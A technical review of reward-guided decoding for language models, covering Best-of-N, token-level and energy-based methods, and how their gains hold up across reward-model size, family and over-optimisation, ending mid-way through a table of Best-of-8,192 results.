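# Reward-guided decoding with imperfect reward models: robustness to the model's size and family, and over-optimisation

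## What is reward-guided decoding, and what would make it robust?

Reward-guided decoding is a group of methods for improving a language model's output without retraining the model. A second model, the reward model, scores candidate responses or parts of them. The decoding procedure (the routine that turns the language model's probabilities into text) uses those scores to determine the output. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, sorts the uses of reward by stage: training the model, guiding it during generation, and correcting the text afterwards. In the broad sense, reward-guided decoding covers the last two stages.

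The appeal of reward-guided decoding is mostly practical. Retraining a large model is expensive, and a developer who changes the objective has to do it again. With reward-guided decoding, the developer replaces only the reward model. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this flexibility with methods that update the weights. But swapping reward models raises the question of how well decoding works with different ones. Reward models vary in size and construction, all of them make mistakes, and a decoder can give their scores more or less weight.

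### The base model and the reward model

A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x and the response so far, s, it assigns a probability p(v | x, s) to every possible next token v. The product of these probabilities along a complete response y is the probability of that response, p(y | x). Here, we treat the base model (the language model whose weights stay fixed) as a probability distribution over responses, and each run draws one response from it. Sampling temperature, stopping rule and length limit all change that distribution, so Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) count them as part of it in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*.

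A reward model is usually the same kind of network with a different output. Developers take a pretrained language model, attach a layer that returns a single number r(x, y), and train it on comparisons in which somebody saw two responses to the same prompt and marked the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the marks with the scores:

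P(a preferred to b | x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a fifty-fifty choice. A lead of one point means that annotators pick the leader 73% of the time, a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average, over all the comparisons, of

loss = −ln σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

which is close to zero when the preferred response leads by a wide margin and grows roughly in proportion to the margin when the order is wrong. Only differences enter the formula. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself, and two reward models may well use quite different ranges. To compare such models at all, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first shifted each one so that the average response of the unguided model scored zero.

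These models are imperfect. The reward model in *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), trained on a standard dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, scored the response annotators preferred higher in 74.58% of held-out pairs. Some of the errors reflect noise in the labels, because annotators can choose either response when the two are close. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) simulated annotators by drawing 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities of a large reward model, and 33.6% of them went against the response with the higher score. An accuracy well below 100% therefore need not mean that the reward model has learned badly, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish label noise from mistakes the model makes consistently.

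### Proxy reward and true reward

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The true reward is whether the advice gets the shirt clean. The people who compared answers for the training data picked whichever of two answers looked better, without testing either, and the reward model learned to predict their picks. Its score is the proxy reward. It will go up for clear steps and sensible products, which mostly do lead to clean shirts, and perhaps also for a confident tone, which doesn't help clean the shirt.

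There are two gaps, one between what people want and what annotators pick, and another between what annotators pick and what the reward model predicts. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, which gives "How helpful is this response?" as an example of an objective too costly to check directly, acknowledges the first gap but sets it aside, as do most experiments. Where a task has checkable answers, as in mathematics, researchers can measure true reward directly. Elsewhere they often use a large reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of true reward. It labels the comparisons, smaller proxy models are trained on those labels, and the gold model then scores the responses the proxies select. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, and the usual measure of its size), and Aouad and colleagues used one with 70 billion. This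 method makes thousands of measurements practical. It also removes the first gap by definition, because the gold model supplies both the labels and the true reward, so any over-optimisation comes from the second gap alone.

Khanov and colleagues report that guidance raised average reward by 19.56%, but they scored the responses with the same reward model that guided decoding, so this is a gain in proxy reward. Their other test is more informative about quality. GPT-4 judged the guided response at least as good as the unguided one in 64.33% of cases. GPT-4's judgment is also a proxy, but the decoder was not optimising for it.

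### The reward-tilted distribution

A decoder that simply hunted for the highest proxy reward among all possible strings of text would have no reason to stay with text that the base model might plausibly write. Many methods therefore aim, exactly or roughly, at a compromise. Among all distributions q over responses, they look for the one that maximises

E_q[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the expected proxy reward. The second charges for departing from the base model, at a price of 1/β, and measures the departure by the KL divergence:

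KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ ln( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ) ]

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the guided distribution, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely guidance has made each response. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical. OpenAI gives an example that helps in interpreting larger values. If guidance amounts to drawing from the base model until a response lands in some approved set, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that set's probability under the base model. The divergence is 0.69 nats if half of the base model's responses are approved, and 6.9 nats if one in a thousand is.

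The compromise has an exact solution, the reward-tilted distribution:

pᵦ(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp( β · r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the base model's average value of exp(β · r), makes the probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof. Solve the definition of pᵦ for r, substitute the result into the objective, and the objective turns into

(1/β) · ln Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ pᵦ)

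The first part does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals pᵦ. So the tilted distribution is the only best choice, and any other q falls short by exactly its divergence from pᵦ, divided by β.

When β is small, the penalty for departing from the base model dominates, and the output stays close to what that model would have written. As β grows, score differences matter more, and probability concentrates on the responses the reward model scores highest. Suppose a base model has just two responses to some prompt, a dull one with probability 0.9 and proxy reward 0, and a better one with probability 0.1 and proxy reward 1. The better response's probability rises to 23% at β = 1 and 79% at β = 3.5, and it is nearly certain at β = 10. The proxy reward is the formula's only measure of quality, so these percentages would be the same if the second response were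 bad and had been given a score of 1 by mistake.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. On this reading, the KL term follows from treating the base model as a prior, so it is more than a safeguard added to the objective. Notation differs between papers. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) multiply the KL term by β where others divide, so a large β in their formulas means weak guidance.

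### Four ways to approach the target

Nobody can compute the tilted distribution directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Practical methods approximate it or settle for something similar.

The simplest is Best-of-N: draw N complete responses from the base model, score each one, return the highest.

y = the yₖ with the largest r(x, yₖ), for y₁, …, y_N drawn from p(· | x)

Only the ranking matters, so stretching or shifting the scores makes no difference. The divergence has a neat formula, and it is worth seeing where it comes from. Let u be the share of the base model's probability that lies on responses scoring below a given one, so that u runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. An ordinary sample has u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N samples has density N · u^(N−1), and this is also the factor by which selection has multiplied the response's probability.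 (At the very top the factor is N, so Best-of-N can never make a response more than N times as likely as before.) The average logarithm of the factor is ln N + (N−1) · E[ln u]. For the best of N samples E[ln u] equals −1/N, which gives

KL = ln N − (N−1)/N

| N | KL from the base model (nats) | An equally drastic cut: keep only |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1 response in 6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1 response in 370 |
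| 8,192 | 8.0 | 1 response in 3,000 |

Divergence grows with the logarithm of N, so a large divergence requires many samples. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 for a single answer.

For years papers stated the formula for best-of-N's divergence from the base model as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the base model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 has the higher reward. Selection can at most make the answer 1 certain, which is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The gap arises because extra draws add little once the samples contain duplicates. The formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the likeliest single response is far below one. Long free-form answers should easily meet that condition at moderate N, but one-word answers will not.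 The same paper shows that the selected response outscores a fresh sample from the base model at most N/(N+1) of the time. At N = 16 that ceiling is already 94%, so a win rate judged by the proxy can barely increase beyond that point, while the divergence can still increase a lot.

A softer variant of best-of-N stays closer to the tilted distribution. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses per prompt and weighted each in proportion to exp(β · r), instead of keeping only the one with the highest reward. This weighting applies the tilt to only the responses drawn.

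Both of these wait until a response is complete before scoring it. The second approach intervenes at every token. In the version of Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, the decoder takes the k likeliest next tokens, appends each in turn to the partial response, scores the results, and samples the next token from

P(v) ∝ p(v | x, s) · exp( β · r(x, s + v) )

In practice, this means adding β times the reward to the model's raw next-token score. Khanov and colleagues use a similar method. They compute (language-model score) + w · (reward) for each of the top k tokens, then either pick the highest-scoring token or sample among them, with w = 1.5 and k = 10 in the main experiments. Deng and Raffel trained their reward model to predict the final rating from every prefix of a text, while Khanov and colleagues trained theirs on whole responses and then applied it to unfinished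 ones, which causes problems of its own. Token-level guidance adds less computation, relative to the base model's own, when the reward model is much smaller than the base model. Deng and Raffel report that a small reward model (GPT-2 Small) adds about 3% when it steers a base model with 65 billion parameters. When the base model is GPT-2 Large, which is much closer in size to the reward model, generation takes 3.4 times as much computation as it does without guidance.

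What a decoder really needs to know about half a sentence is how the finished text is likely to turn out. Controlled decoding, the third approach, trains a separate scorer for this purpose. Its target is the value function V(x, s), the average final reward if the base model completes the response from s onwards, and the next token comes from

P(v) ∝ p(v | x, s) · exp( λ · V(x, s + v) )

with λ as the guidance strength. Mudgal and colleagues train the scorer in two ways. One lets the base model finish many responses and fits the prediction at every intermediate point to the reward that eventually arrived. The other requires consistency between neighbouring steps: the value now should equal the average value one token later, and at the end of the text it should equal the reward. They also use the scorer in blocks, drawing K continuations of M tokens each, keeping the one with the highest value,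 and carrying on from there. This reached the same reward as Best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples. The saving comes from selecting again and again, and the divergence adds up accordingly. With K = 4 and eight blocks the upper bound is 5.1 nats, against 0.6 for an ordinary best of four.

Even a perfect value function does not quite reproduce the tilted distribution over whole responses. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the correction needed. When the reward is given only at the end, the correction replaces the exponential of the average reward with the average of the exponential, taken over possible continuations. Suppose one token leads reliably to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. A value function rates them the same, but the exact tilt gives the risky token about one and a half times the weight of the safe one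 at β = 1, and about ten times at β = 3. Strong tilting therefore favours tokens with a chance of a very high score, which is harmless if high scores are trustworthy. The paper's sampler estimates the correction by generating trial continuations, and it keeps a population of partial drafts, copying those with high reward and dropping the others.

The fourth approach starts from a finished draft and revises it. Wang and colleagues, whose method goes by the name Energy-Based Decoding, draw four drafts and keep the best. The decoder then chooses a cut point at random, keeps the text before it, and has the base model write a new ending. It accepts the new version with probability

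min( 1, exp( β · [ S(new) − S(old) ] ) )

where S is the proxy reward minus the mean of the four initial drafts, divided by their standard deviation. A better-scoring version always replaces the old one. At their setting of β = 3.5, a version one standard deviation worse still gets through 3% of the time. This is a Metropolis–Hastings procedure, a standard way of sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant. Ordinarily it would also have to compare how probable the base model finds each version, but since the base model itself writes the new endings, those terms cancel and only the scores remain. Run for long enough, the procedure samples from the tilted distribution. Wang and colleagues stop after twelve revisions, so what they get is an approximation. One consequence of the standardised score is easy to miss. If the four drafts happened to score almost alike, a tiny difference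 in raw reward becomes a large difference in S, and the same β pushes much harder on that prompt than on another.

Each method has its own parameter for guidance strength (N, β, w or λ). KL divergence is a sensible measure of that strength within a single method, but it is at best a rough one across methods, and Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare them. In their experiments, reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, produced far more divergence than Best-of-N for a similar effect on reward. A change of wording unrelated to reward also adds divergence without increasing reward.

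### Three things "robust" can mean

A claim that reward-guided decoding is robust may refer to the reward model's size, its family, or the strength of guidance. Decoding is robust to size if the gains persist when the reward model is replaced with a smaller or larger one from the same family, meaning one with the same pretrained backbone and training recipe. It is robust to family if the gains persist when the replacement has a different backbone, preference data or training method. The possible replacements vary widely, and Wu's survey includes models that write critiques instead of returning only a number, as well as models that grade each step of an argument instead of the final result. Decoding is robust to guidance strength if true reward keeps rising, or at least does not fall, as the decoder optimises harder against the same reward model. This robustness fails under over-optimisation,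 when proxy reward rises while true reward falls. Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Evidence for one of these does not necessarily carry over to another, and most experiments vary only one or two. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of size by comparing reward models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters at a single setting (β = 3.5, four drafts, twelve revisions). Aouad and colleagues varied size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and also raised N to 8,192, but every proxy came from the Qwen3 family. Gao and colleagues also varied both size and optimisation strength, but all their proxies used the GPT-3 architecture.

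Finding that a small reward model guides as well as a large one at one optimisation strength is weak evidence that it will do so at a higher strength. Suppose that one in 5,000 of the base model's responses is worthless, and that the small reward model scores it above everything else. The large model scores it correctly, and the two are otherwise equally good. Best-of-N with the small model then selects a worthless response whenever one appears among the N samples. At N = 16 this happens on 0.3% of prompts, which no benchmark of ordinary size would detect. An experimenter would conclude, correctly, that the small model guides as well as the large one at N = 16. But at N = 1,000 a worthless response would be selected on 18% of prompts, and at N = 8,192 on 81%.

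In the same example, both reward models could instead have the same quirk, perhaps because they learned from the same comparisons. They would then agree at every N, and the size test would show no difference however strong the guidance, even as the output became very bad with either model. Agreement between sizes is therefore as compatible with a shared failure as with safety under strong guidance. Switching to a different model family may expose the quirk if the new model's training did not reproduce it, but only when guidance is strong enough for the bad response to have a real chance of appearing.

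Wang and colleagues use a mild setting by this standard. Their reward model scores sixteen texts per prompt, made up of four drafts and twelve revisions. These are not independent samples, since each revision builds on the last, but the search is tiny next to the thousands of candidates that Gao and Aouad went through. A test of robustness to strength has to hold the reward model fixed, increase the strength well past everyday use, and grade the output by something other than the score that selected it. Aouad and colleagues did this by scoring 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts with both the proxy and the gold model, so that one pool of text yields the whole curve from N = 1 upwards.

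## Does a small reward model guide as well as a large one?

The most direct evidence comes from a single experiment, in which Wang and colleagues ran the same decoder with reward models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They concluded that the gains are robust to the reward model's size. Their results on mathematics support this, but their results on code don't. On code, the smallest reward model did best by a wide margin, and with one of the base models the three larger ones barely improved on unguided decoding.

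### How Energy-Based Decoding works

Wang and colleagues designed Energy-Based Decoding for pre-trained models that have not been trained to follow instructions. Such a model continues text, so it may continue an exam question with an answer, more questions or a textbook reference. If it doesn't answer, its benchmark score understates what it can do. Guidance should steer it towards answers.

The decoder starts from the best of four drafts and revises it over twelve rounds. In each round, it divides the current draft into twelve blocks, cuts it at a randomly chosen block boundary, and accepts or rejects a new ending according to its standardised reward S, with β = 3.5. The mean and standard deviation used to compute S come from the four initial drafts and stay fixed for that prompt. The base model writes at temperature 1, with a limit of 3,072 tokens.

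The name comes from physics. The reward-tilted distribution is proportional to exp(−E), where the energy E = −ln p(y | x) − β · S(y) is low for responses that are both plausible and well rewarded.

Although the base model's probabilities are part of that energy, they don't appear in the acceptance rule. A Metropolis–Hastings sampler accepts a move from y to y′ with probability min(1, A), where

A = [ p(y′ | x) · exp(β · S(y′)) · Q(y | y′) ] / [ p(y | x) · exp(β · S(y)) · Q(y′ | y) ]

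and Q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current draft is y. Let a be the beginning that both versions share, b the old ending and b′ the new one. The base model writes from left to right, so

p(y | x) = p(a | x) · p(b | x, a) and p(y′ | x) = p(a | x) · p(b′ | x, a)

To propose y′, the decoder picks the cut, with probability P(c), and the base model then writes b′. The reverse move needs the same cut followed by b. Hence

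Q(y′ | y) = P(c) · p(b′ | x, a) and Q(y | y′) = P(c) · p(b | x, a)

With these substitutions, everything in A except the rewards becomes

[ p(a | x) · p(b′ | x, a) · P(c) · p(b | x, a) ] / [ p(a | x) · p(b | x, a) · P(c) · p(b′ | x, a) ] = 1

The other factors in the numerator and denominator cancel, leaving exp(β · [S(y′) − S(y)]), so the decoder never has to compute a whole draft's probability under the base model. Each round requires generating one new ending and calling the reward model once.

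The proof requires P(c) to be equal in both directions. Wang and colleagues state this condition, but their procedure may not quite meet it. The twelve blocks come from the current draft, so the possible cuts move whenever the draft changes length, and the cut that produced a new version may not be available for the reverse move. The resulting error is probably small compared with the error from stopping after twelve rounds.

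Stopping early matters more, because the decoder falls well short of its target. If the base model's standardised rewards follow a bell curve, tilting at β = 3.5 raises the average reward by 3.5 standard deviations, which gives a divergence of β²/2, or 6.1 nats, from the base model. Best-of-N would need about 1,200 samples to reach that divergence. Energy-Based Decoding scores only sixteen texts, and the best of sixteen independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. In practice, the method is a short search for higher reward that starts from the best of four drafts. Across the thirty worked examples in the paper's appendix, the median acceptance rate is 20%, and in two of them the decoder accepted no revisions.

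### The results by size

Math500 has 500 competition problems, GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and HumanEval has 164 programming tasks with automatic tests. The score on each of these three is the fraction solved. WritingBench tests open-ended writing and uses its own scale. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B-Base are pre-trained models from Alibaba.

| Base model | Reward model | Math500 | GPQA | HumanEval | WritingBench |
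|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 0.558 | 0.222 | 0.415 | 3.243 |
| | 0.6B | 0.720 | 0.328 | 0.622 | 4.322 |
| | 1.7B | 0.670 | 0.277 | 0.470 | 4.049 |
| | 4B | 0.724 | 0.323 | 0.524 | 4.035 |
| | 8B | 0.722 | 0.273 | 0.500 | 4.060 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | none | 0.690 | 0.343 | 0.598 | 5.196 |
| | 0.6B | 0.792 | 0.414 | 0.689 | 5.862 |
| | 1.7B | 0.786 | 0.368 | 0.597 | 5.660 |
| | 4B | 0.790 | 0.358 | 0.604 | 5.635 |
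| | 8B | 0.818 | 0.398 | 0.610 | 5.643 |

Wang and colleagues also tried a larger base model, Qwen2.5-14B, but they don't report its benchmark scores without guidance, so the gain from guidance is unknown. Its guided scores don't consistently rise or fall with the reward model's size. They range from 0.722 to 0.732 on Math500, from 0.353 to 0.368 on GPQA, and from 0.518 to 0.561 on HumanEval. On WritingBench, it scores about 4.2 with the 1.7B and 8B reward models and about 3.7 with the other two.

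The Math500 results are the strongest evidence of robustness to the reward model's size, and the only results Wang and colleagues cite on this question. Qwen2.5-7B answered 360 problems correctly with the smallest reward model and 361 with the largest, compared with 279 without guidance. Across all three base models, the totals for the four reward models, from smallest to largest, were 1,118, 1,094, 1,118 and 1,132 correct answers out of 1,500. The largest is ahead of the smallest by less than one percentage point.

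The pattern on HumanEval is quite different, with the smallest reward model giving the best results for both models. Qwen2.5-7B solved 68 tasks unguided, and 102, 77, 86 and 82 with the four reward models, from smallest to largest. Qwen3-8B-Base solved 98 unguided, then 113, 98, 99 and 100. (The 0.597 and 0.598 in the table are both 98 tasks out of 164, rounded differently.) With a dozen rewrites per task, the 8B reward model gained Qwen3-8B-Base two tasks over unguided decoding, while the 0.6B model gained it fifteen.

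### How much of this is noise?

A score near 0.5 on 164 tasks has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or 3.9 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The smallest reward model's lead over the largest on HumanEval is therefore a little over two standard errors for Qwen2.5-7B and one and a half for Qwen3-8B-Base. Because every reward model was tested on the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but Wang and colleagues publish only totals. These leads are suggestive, but they are not enough to conclude that small reward models are better at judging code.

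The same noise weakens the claim that guidance is robust to the reward model's size. Comparing two totals on HumanEval would reliably detect only gaps of at least about 15 points, and guidance improved scores on that benchmark by 0 to 21 points. A real difference of five or ten points between two sizes could easily go unnoticed. Even the near-tie on Math500 is compatible with a true gap of about five points in either direction.

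Wang and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42 and report no repeated runs, but other figures in their paper suggest how much results might vary between runs. In the main results, guidance raises Qwen2.5-7B from 0.558 to 0.720 on Math500, while in a separate analysis of answer format it raises the same model from 0.628 to 0.648. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The guided scores alone differ by seven points, more than the difference between any two reward-model sizes on Math500. Grading also adds some error. In one worked example, a GPQA response is marked correct although the compound it names is option B and the right answer is C.

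Still, chance doesn't fully explain the pattern. The 0.6B reward model has the best score in six of the eight comparisons in the table. If all four reward models were equally good and the comparisons were independent, one of them would score best in at least six comparisons about once in sixty experiments.

Tuning may have favoured the 0.6B reward model, which was used for the paper's headline scores for these two base models. In the search for good settings, the best accuracy was 0.792, both for β = 3.5 and for twelve revisions. This is also the headline Math500 score of Qwen3-8B-Base. Wang and colleagues say only that they used a "validation set", but the match suggests that they tuned on Math500 itself with the 0.6B reward model, then used the same settings for the other reward models. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though. On Math500, where it should have helped the 0.6B reward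 model most, the 8B one does better with Qwen3-8B-Base, and the small model's advantage appears on code, science and writing.

The headline figures may also come from favourable runs. One table in the paper lists an "average" for guided decoding beside unguided scores identical to those of Llama-3-8B, one of the other base models. The average is lower than Llama-3-8B's headline result on all four benchmarks in the table. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, the average is 1.6, compared with a headline score of 3.9 and an unguided score of 1.5. Wang and colleagues don't explain what they averaged over. If it was reward-model sizes or repeated runs, the rows for the 0.6B model probably overstate how well it guides decoding.

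In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues also claim robustness across reward-model families, but the size comparison doesn't support this. They never name their reward models, although the four sizes match those of the Qwen3 series, which suggests a single family. The appendix contains worked examples but no second set of reward models. The base models come from several families (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Olmo), but varying the base model doesn't test robustness to the reward model's family. The next section covers comparisons that do change the reward model's family.

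A smaller reward model mainly saves memory. With Qwen2.5-7B on Math500, replacing the 8B reward model with the 0.6B one cut memory use from 29.6 to 16.4 gigabytes. However, each question took 66 seconds with the small reward model, compared with 51 with the large one. Most of the time goes into writing the drafts, because the base model generates them token by token, whereas the reward model scores each finished draft in a single pass.

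### What the reward model has to tell apart

Size may have made so little difference on Math500 partly because much of the reward model's work was easy. In the worked examples, Llama-3-8B's unguided responses include an empty one, a citation of a chemistry textbook and a choice of option E on a question with four options. A reward model with far fewer than 8 billion parameters should be able to prefer an answer to any of these. Unguided Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.222 on GPQA, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing, so always choosing one of the permitted letters, even at random, would improve its score. With the 8B reward model it reaches 0.273, not far above guessing.

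Counting the Math500 responses that put a final answer in a box, as the task requires, gives some idea of how much of the gain is of this kind. For Qwen2.5-7B, guidance raised that share from 75.2% to 80.9%, while accuracy rose from 62.8% to 64.8%. Assuming that only boxed answers can count as correct, the proportion of boxed answers that were right fell slightly, from 84% to 80%, so guidance in that run produced more answers without making them better. Guidance helped more with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Wang and colleagues had briefly trained on the Dolly instruction dataset. The share of responses with boxed answers rose from 51% to 73% and accuracy from 4.8% to 13.6%, so the proportion of boxed answers that were right about doubled.

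Size seems to matter more when the reward model has to judge reasoning. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) describes a method in which a reward model chooses between possible steps in a mathematical solution. A reward model built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct consistently gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than one built from the 7B version, and it picked steps more precisely. The 7B reward model still clearly beat majority voting, which samples many solutions and takes the most common answer. These results don't directly contradict those of Wang and colleagues, whose largest reward model had 8 billion parameters and judged whole responses rather than single steps.

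A larger reward model can help only if it is more accurate on the responses that the base model writes. In *ETS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how much that accuracy matters by changing the reward while keeping the base model and search method the same. Their decoder, Energy-Guided Test-Time Scaling, writes a response in stages. At each stage, it draws several candidate continuations and completes each one a few times. It averages exp(β · r) over each candidate's completions, then selects a candidate with probability proportional to that average. The average estimates the exact token-level correction for the reward-tilted distribution, applied to longer pieces of text.

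Li and colleagues use no learned reward model. By default, a completion gets a reward of 1 if its final answer agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. They use the equivalent of β = 10, which gives a completion that agrees with the majority about 22,000 times the weight of one that disagrees. They compared this reward with three measures of the base model's confidence, and with a perfect reward that checks the final answer against the correct one. The scores below are percentages on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems, with Qwen3-8B as the base model. Without guidance, the base model solves 89.4%.

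| Reward | Best-of-N | ETS |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the response | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Low entropy of the next-token predictions | 90.3 | 89.5 |
| Distance of those predictions from uniform | 90.1 | 89.5 |
| Agreement with the majority answer | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| Agreement with the correct answer | 98.1 | 97.6 |

Changing the reward makes far more difference here than changing the search. The three confidence measures barely improve results however the decoder uses them, and selecting for high probability does slightly worse than not selecting. The majority vote gains nearly five points, well beyond the sampling error on 1,319 problems, and its mistakes account for the remaining 3.4 points between it and the perfect reward. The vote also needs no reward model, so it is a strong baseline for a small reward model wherever answers are short enough that identical ones can be counted.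 Wang and colleagues didn't include the vote in their comparison. They also left out Best-of-16 with the same reward model, so it is unclear how much the twelve revisions add to simple selection.

In a faster variant of *ETS*, Qwen3-1.7B generates the trial completions instead of Qwen3-8B, but it does not judge them. The decoder corrects for the change of model by weighting each completion by the ratio of its probability under the large model to its probability under the small one. Accuracy on MATH500 drops from 72.4% to 66.2%, compared with 60.0% without guidance. The drop comes from noisier estimates, so it is not evidence about small reward models.

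Newer work also varies the reward model when guiding diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill in several tokens at a time. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, compute how the reward would change with each token's probabilities (the gradient) and shift those probabilities in the direction that raises it. This calculation requires continuous inputs, but reward models are trained only on real tokens. Their method therefore gives the reward model a blend of an average over possible tokens and one sampled token, weighted towards the average where the language model is confident and towards the sampled token where it isn't. The experiments use four reward models, mainly to compare this blend with earlier ways of computing the gradient.

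*FastGuide* (2026) speeds up this kind of guidance and tests the speed-up with reward models built on Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B (used in the main experiments) and Llama-3.1-8B. The faster version kept the performance of the slower one with all three. The speed-up could pass this test even if guidance with the 0.6B reward model produced much worse text than guidance with the 8B one. A larger reward model slows decoding considerably, because the decoder repeatedly computes gradients through it while filling in the text. With the 8B model, a generation took 88.1 seconds before the speed-up and 17.9 after. A small reward model therefore saves time here, which it didn't do in Energy-Based Decoding.

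### Small reward models with much larger base models

Developers often want a small reward model to steer a base model that is too big to retrain, rather than to replace a large reward model. In 2023, Deng and Raffel used a reward model of 124 million parameters to guide LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters away from toxic text. They drew 25 continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts for which a separate toxicity classifier flagged at least one. At β = 100, the guidance was almost as effective on the 65B model, where that share fell from 21.5% to 8.1%, as on the 7B model, where it fell from 21.2% to 7.2%.

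The reward model worked much better on GPT-2 Large, where the same β reduced the share from 25.7% to 0.5%. Deng and Raffel suspect that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, explains the difference. Their reward model was a version of GPT-2 Small, which shares a tokenizer with GPT-2 Large but not with LLaMA, and text split in an unfamiliar way could distort its scores. They recommend a small reward model from the base model's own family. The flat results from 7B to 65B fit this explanation, since a problem caused by the base model's size should have grown with it. However, toxicity is fairly easy to recognise, and a 124-million-parameter model's success with it may not extend to judging whether an argument is correct.

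Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, took on a broader task, making responses better in general, and built a reward model for guiding one token at a time. Theirs is itself a language model π, and it defines the reward of a response as the sum of its own log-probabilities:

r(x, y) = Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

They train π on ordinary preference pairs with the usual loss, so that preferred responses get higher sums. The decoder then samples each token from

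P(v) ∝ p(v | x, s) · π(v | x, s)^β

(Xu and colleagues write 1/β for the exponent.) One pass through each model scores every possible next token, with no need to complete the response first.

Requiring a reward to be a log-probability rules nothing out in principle. Subtracting ln Σ_z exp(r(x, z)) from any reward r, where the sum runs over all responses z to the prompt x, gives the logarithm of a proper probability distribution. The subtracted term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so neither the predicted preferences nor the reward-tilted distribution changes. However, a small network may not be able to learn the distribution well, and sampling token by token still only approximates the tilt over whole responses.

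Xu and colleagues trained a 7B reward model and used it to guide the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Tulu 2, a family of open models. They compared guidance with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the base model's own weights on preference pairs and which Tulu 2's developers had applied separately at each size. They measured how often each method's responses beat those of the unguided 7B model on 805 prompts, with and without a correction for length. Guidance beat DPO at 7B, nearly matched it at 13B, and at 70B achieved more than 70% of DPO's improvement over the unguided model. It also beat Best-of-16 with a conventional 7B reward model at all three sizes, although Best-of-16 requires sixteen complete responses from the base model for every one it returns.

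Recovering over 70% of the benefit is worthwhile for anyone who can't afford to train a 70B model, but the fraction recovered shrinks as the base model grows. Perhaps a 7B reward model can't distinguish between some of a 70B model's responses that a larger reward model could tell apart. DPO may also simply work better at 70B, or the same token-level adjustment may suit a stronger model less well. Guiding the 70B model with a 70B reward model trained on the same data would help separate these explanations, but the Tulu 2 experiment used only 7B reward models.

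## Do the gains survive a change of reward-model family, and can a benchmark predict it?

Best-of-N can make a base model much better at mathematics with one reward model and make the same base model worse with another. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports both outcomes in tests with four public reward models. The usual way to predict which outcome a reward model will produce is a benchmark that measures how often it scores the better response higher. Such benchmarks predict Best-of-N results fairly well when N is small and the reward models differ a lot in quality. The evidence for token-level guidance is weaker and less encouraging.

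### Best-of-8,192 with four reward models

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt with a base model, Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. They repeatedly sampled 8,192 responses from this pool and took the one with the highest proxy reward in each sample. All the questions have known answers, so accuracy serves as the true reward. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the unguided model, with the published error bars. MATH contains competition problems, and the MMLU column covers the mathematics and chemistry parts of a large multiple-choice exam.

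| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4B | −5.6 ± 1.1 | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 3.3 ± 4.0 |
| Gemma-RM | 2B | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 15.4 ± 4.3 |
| Llama-RM | 3B | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 41.7 ± 4.4 |
| ArmoRM | 7B | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 16.2 ± 6.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

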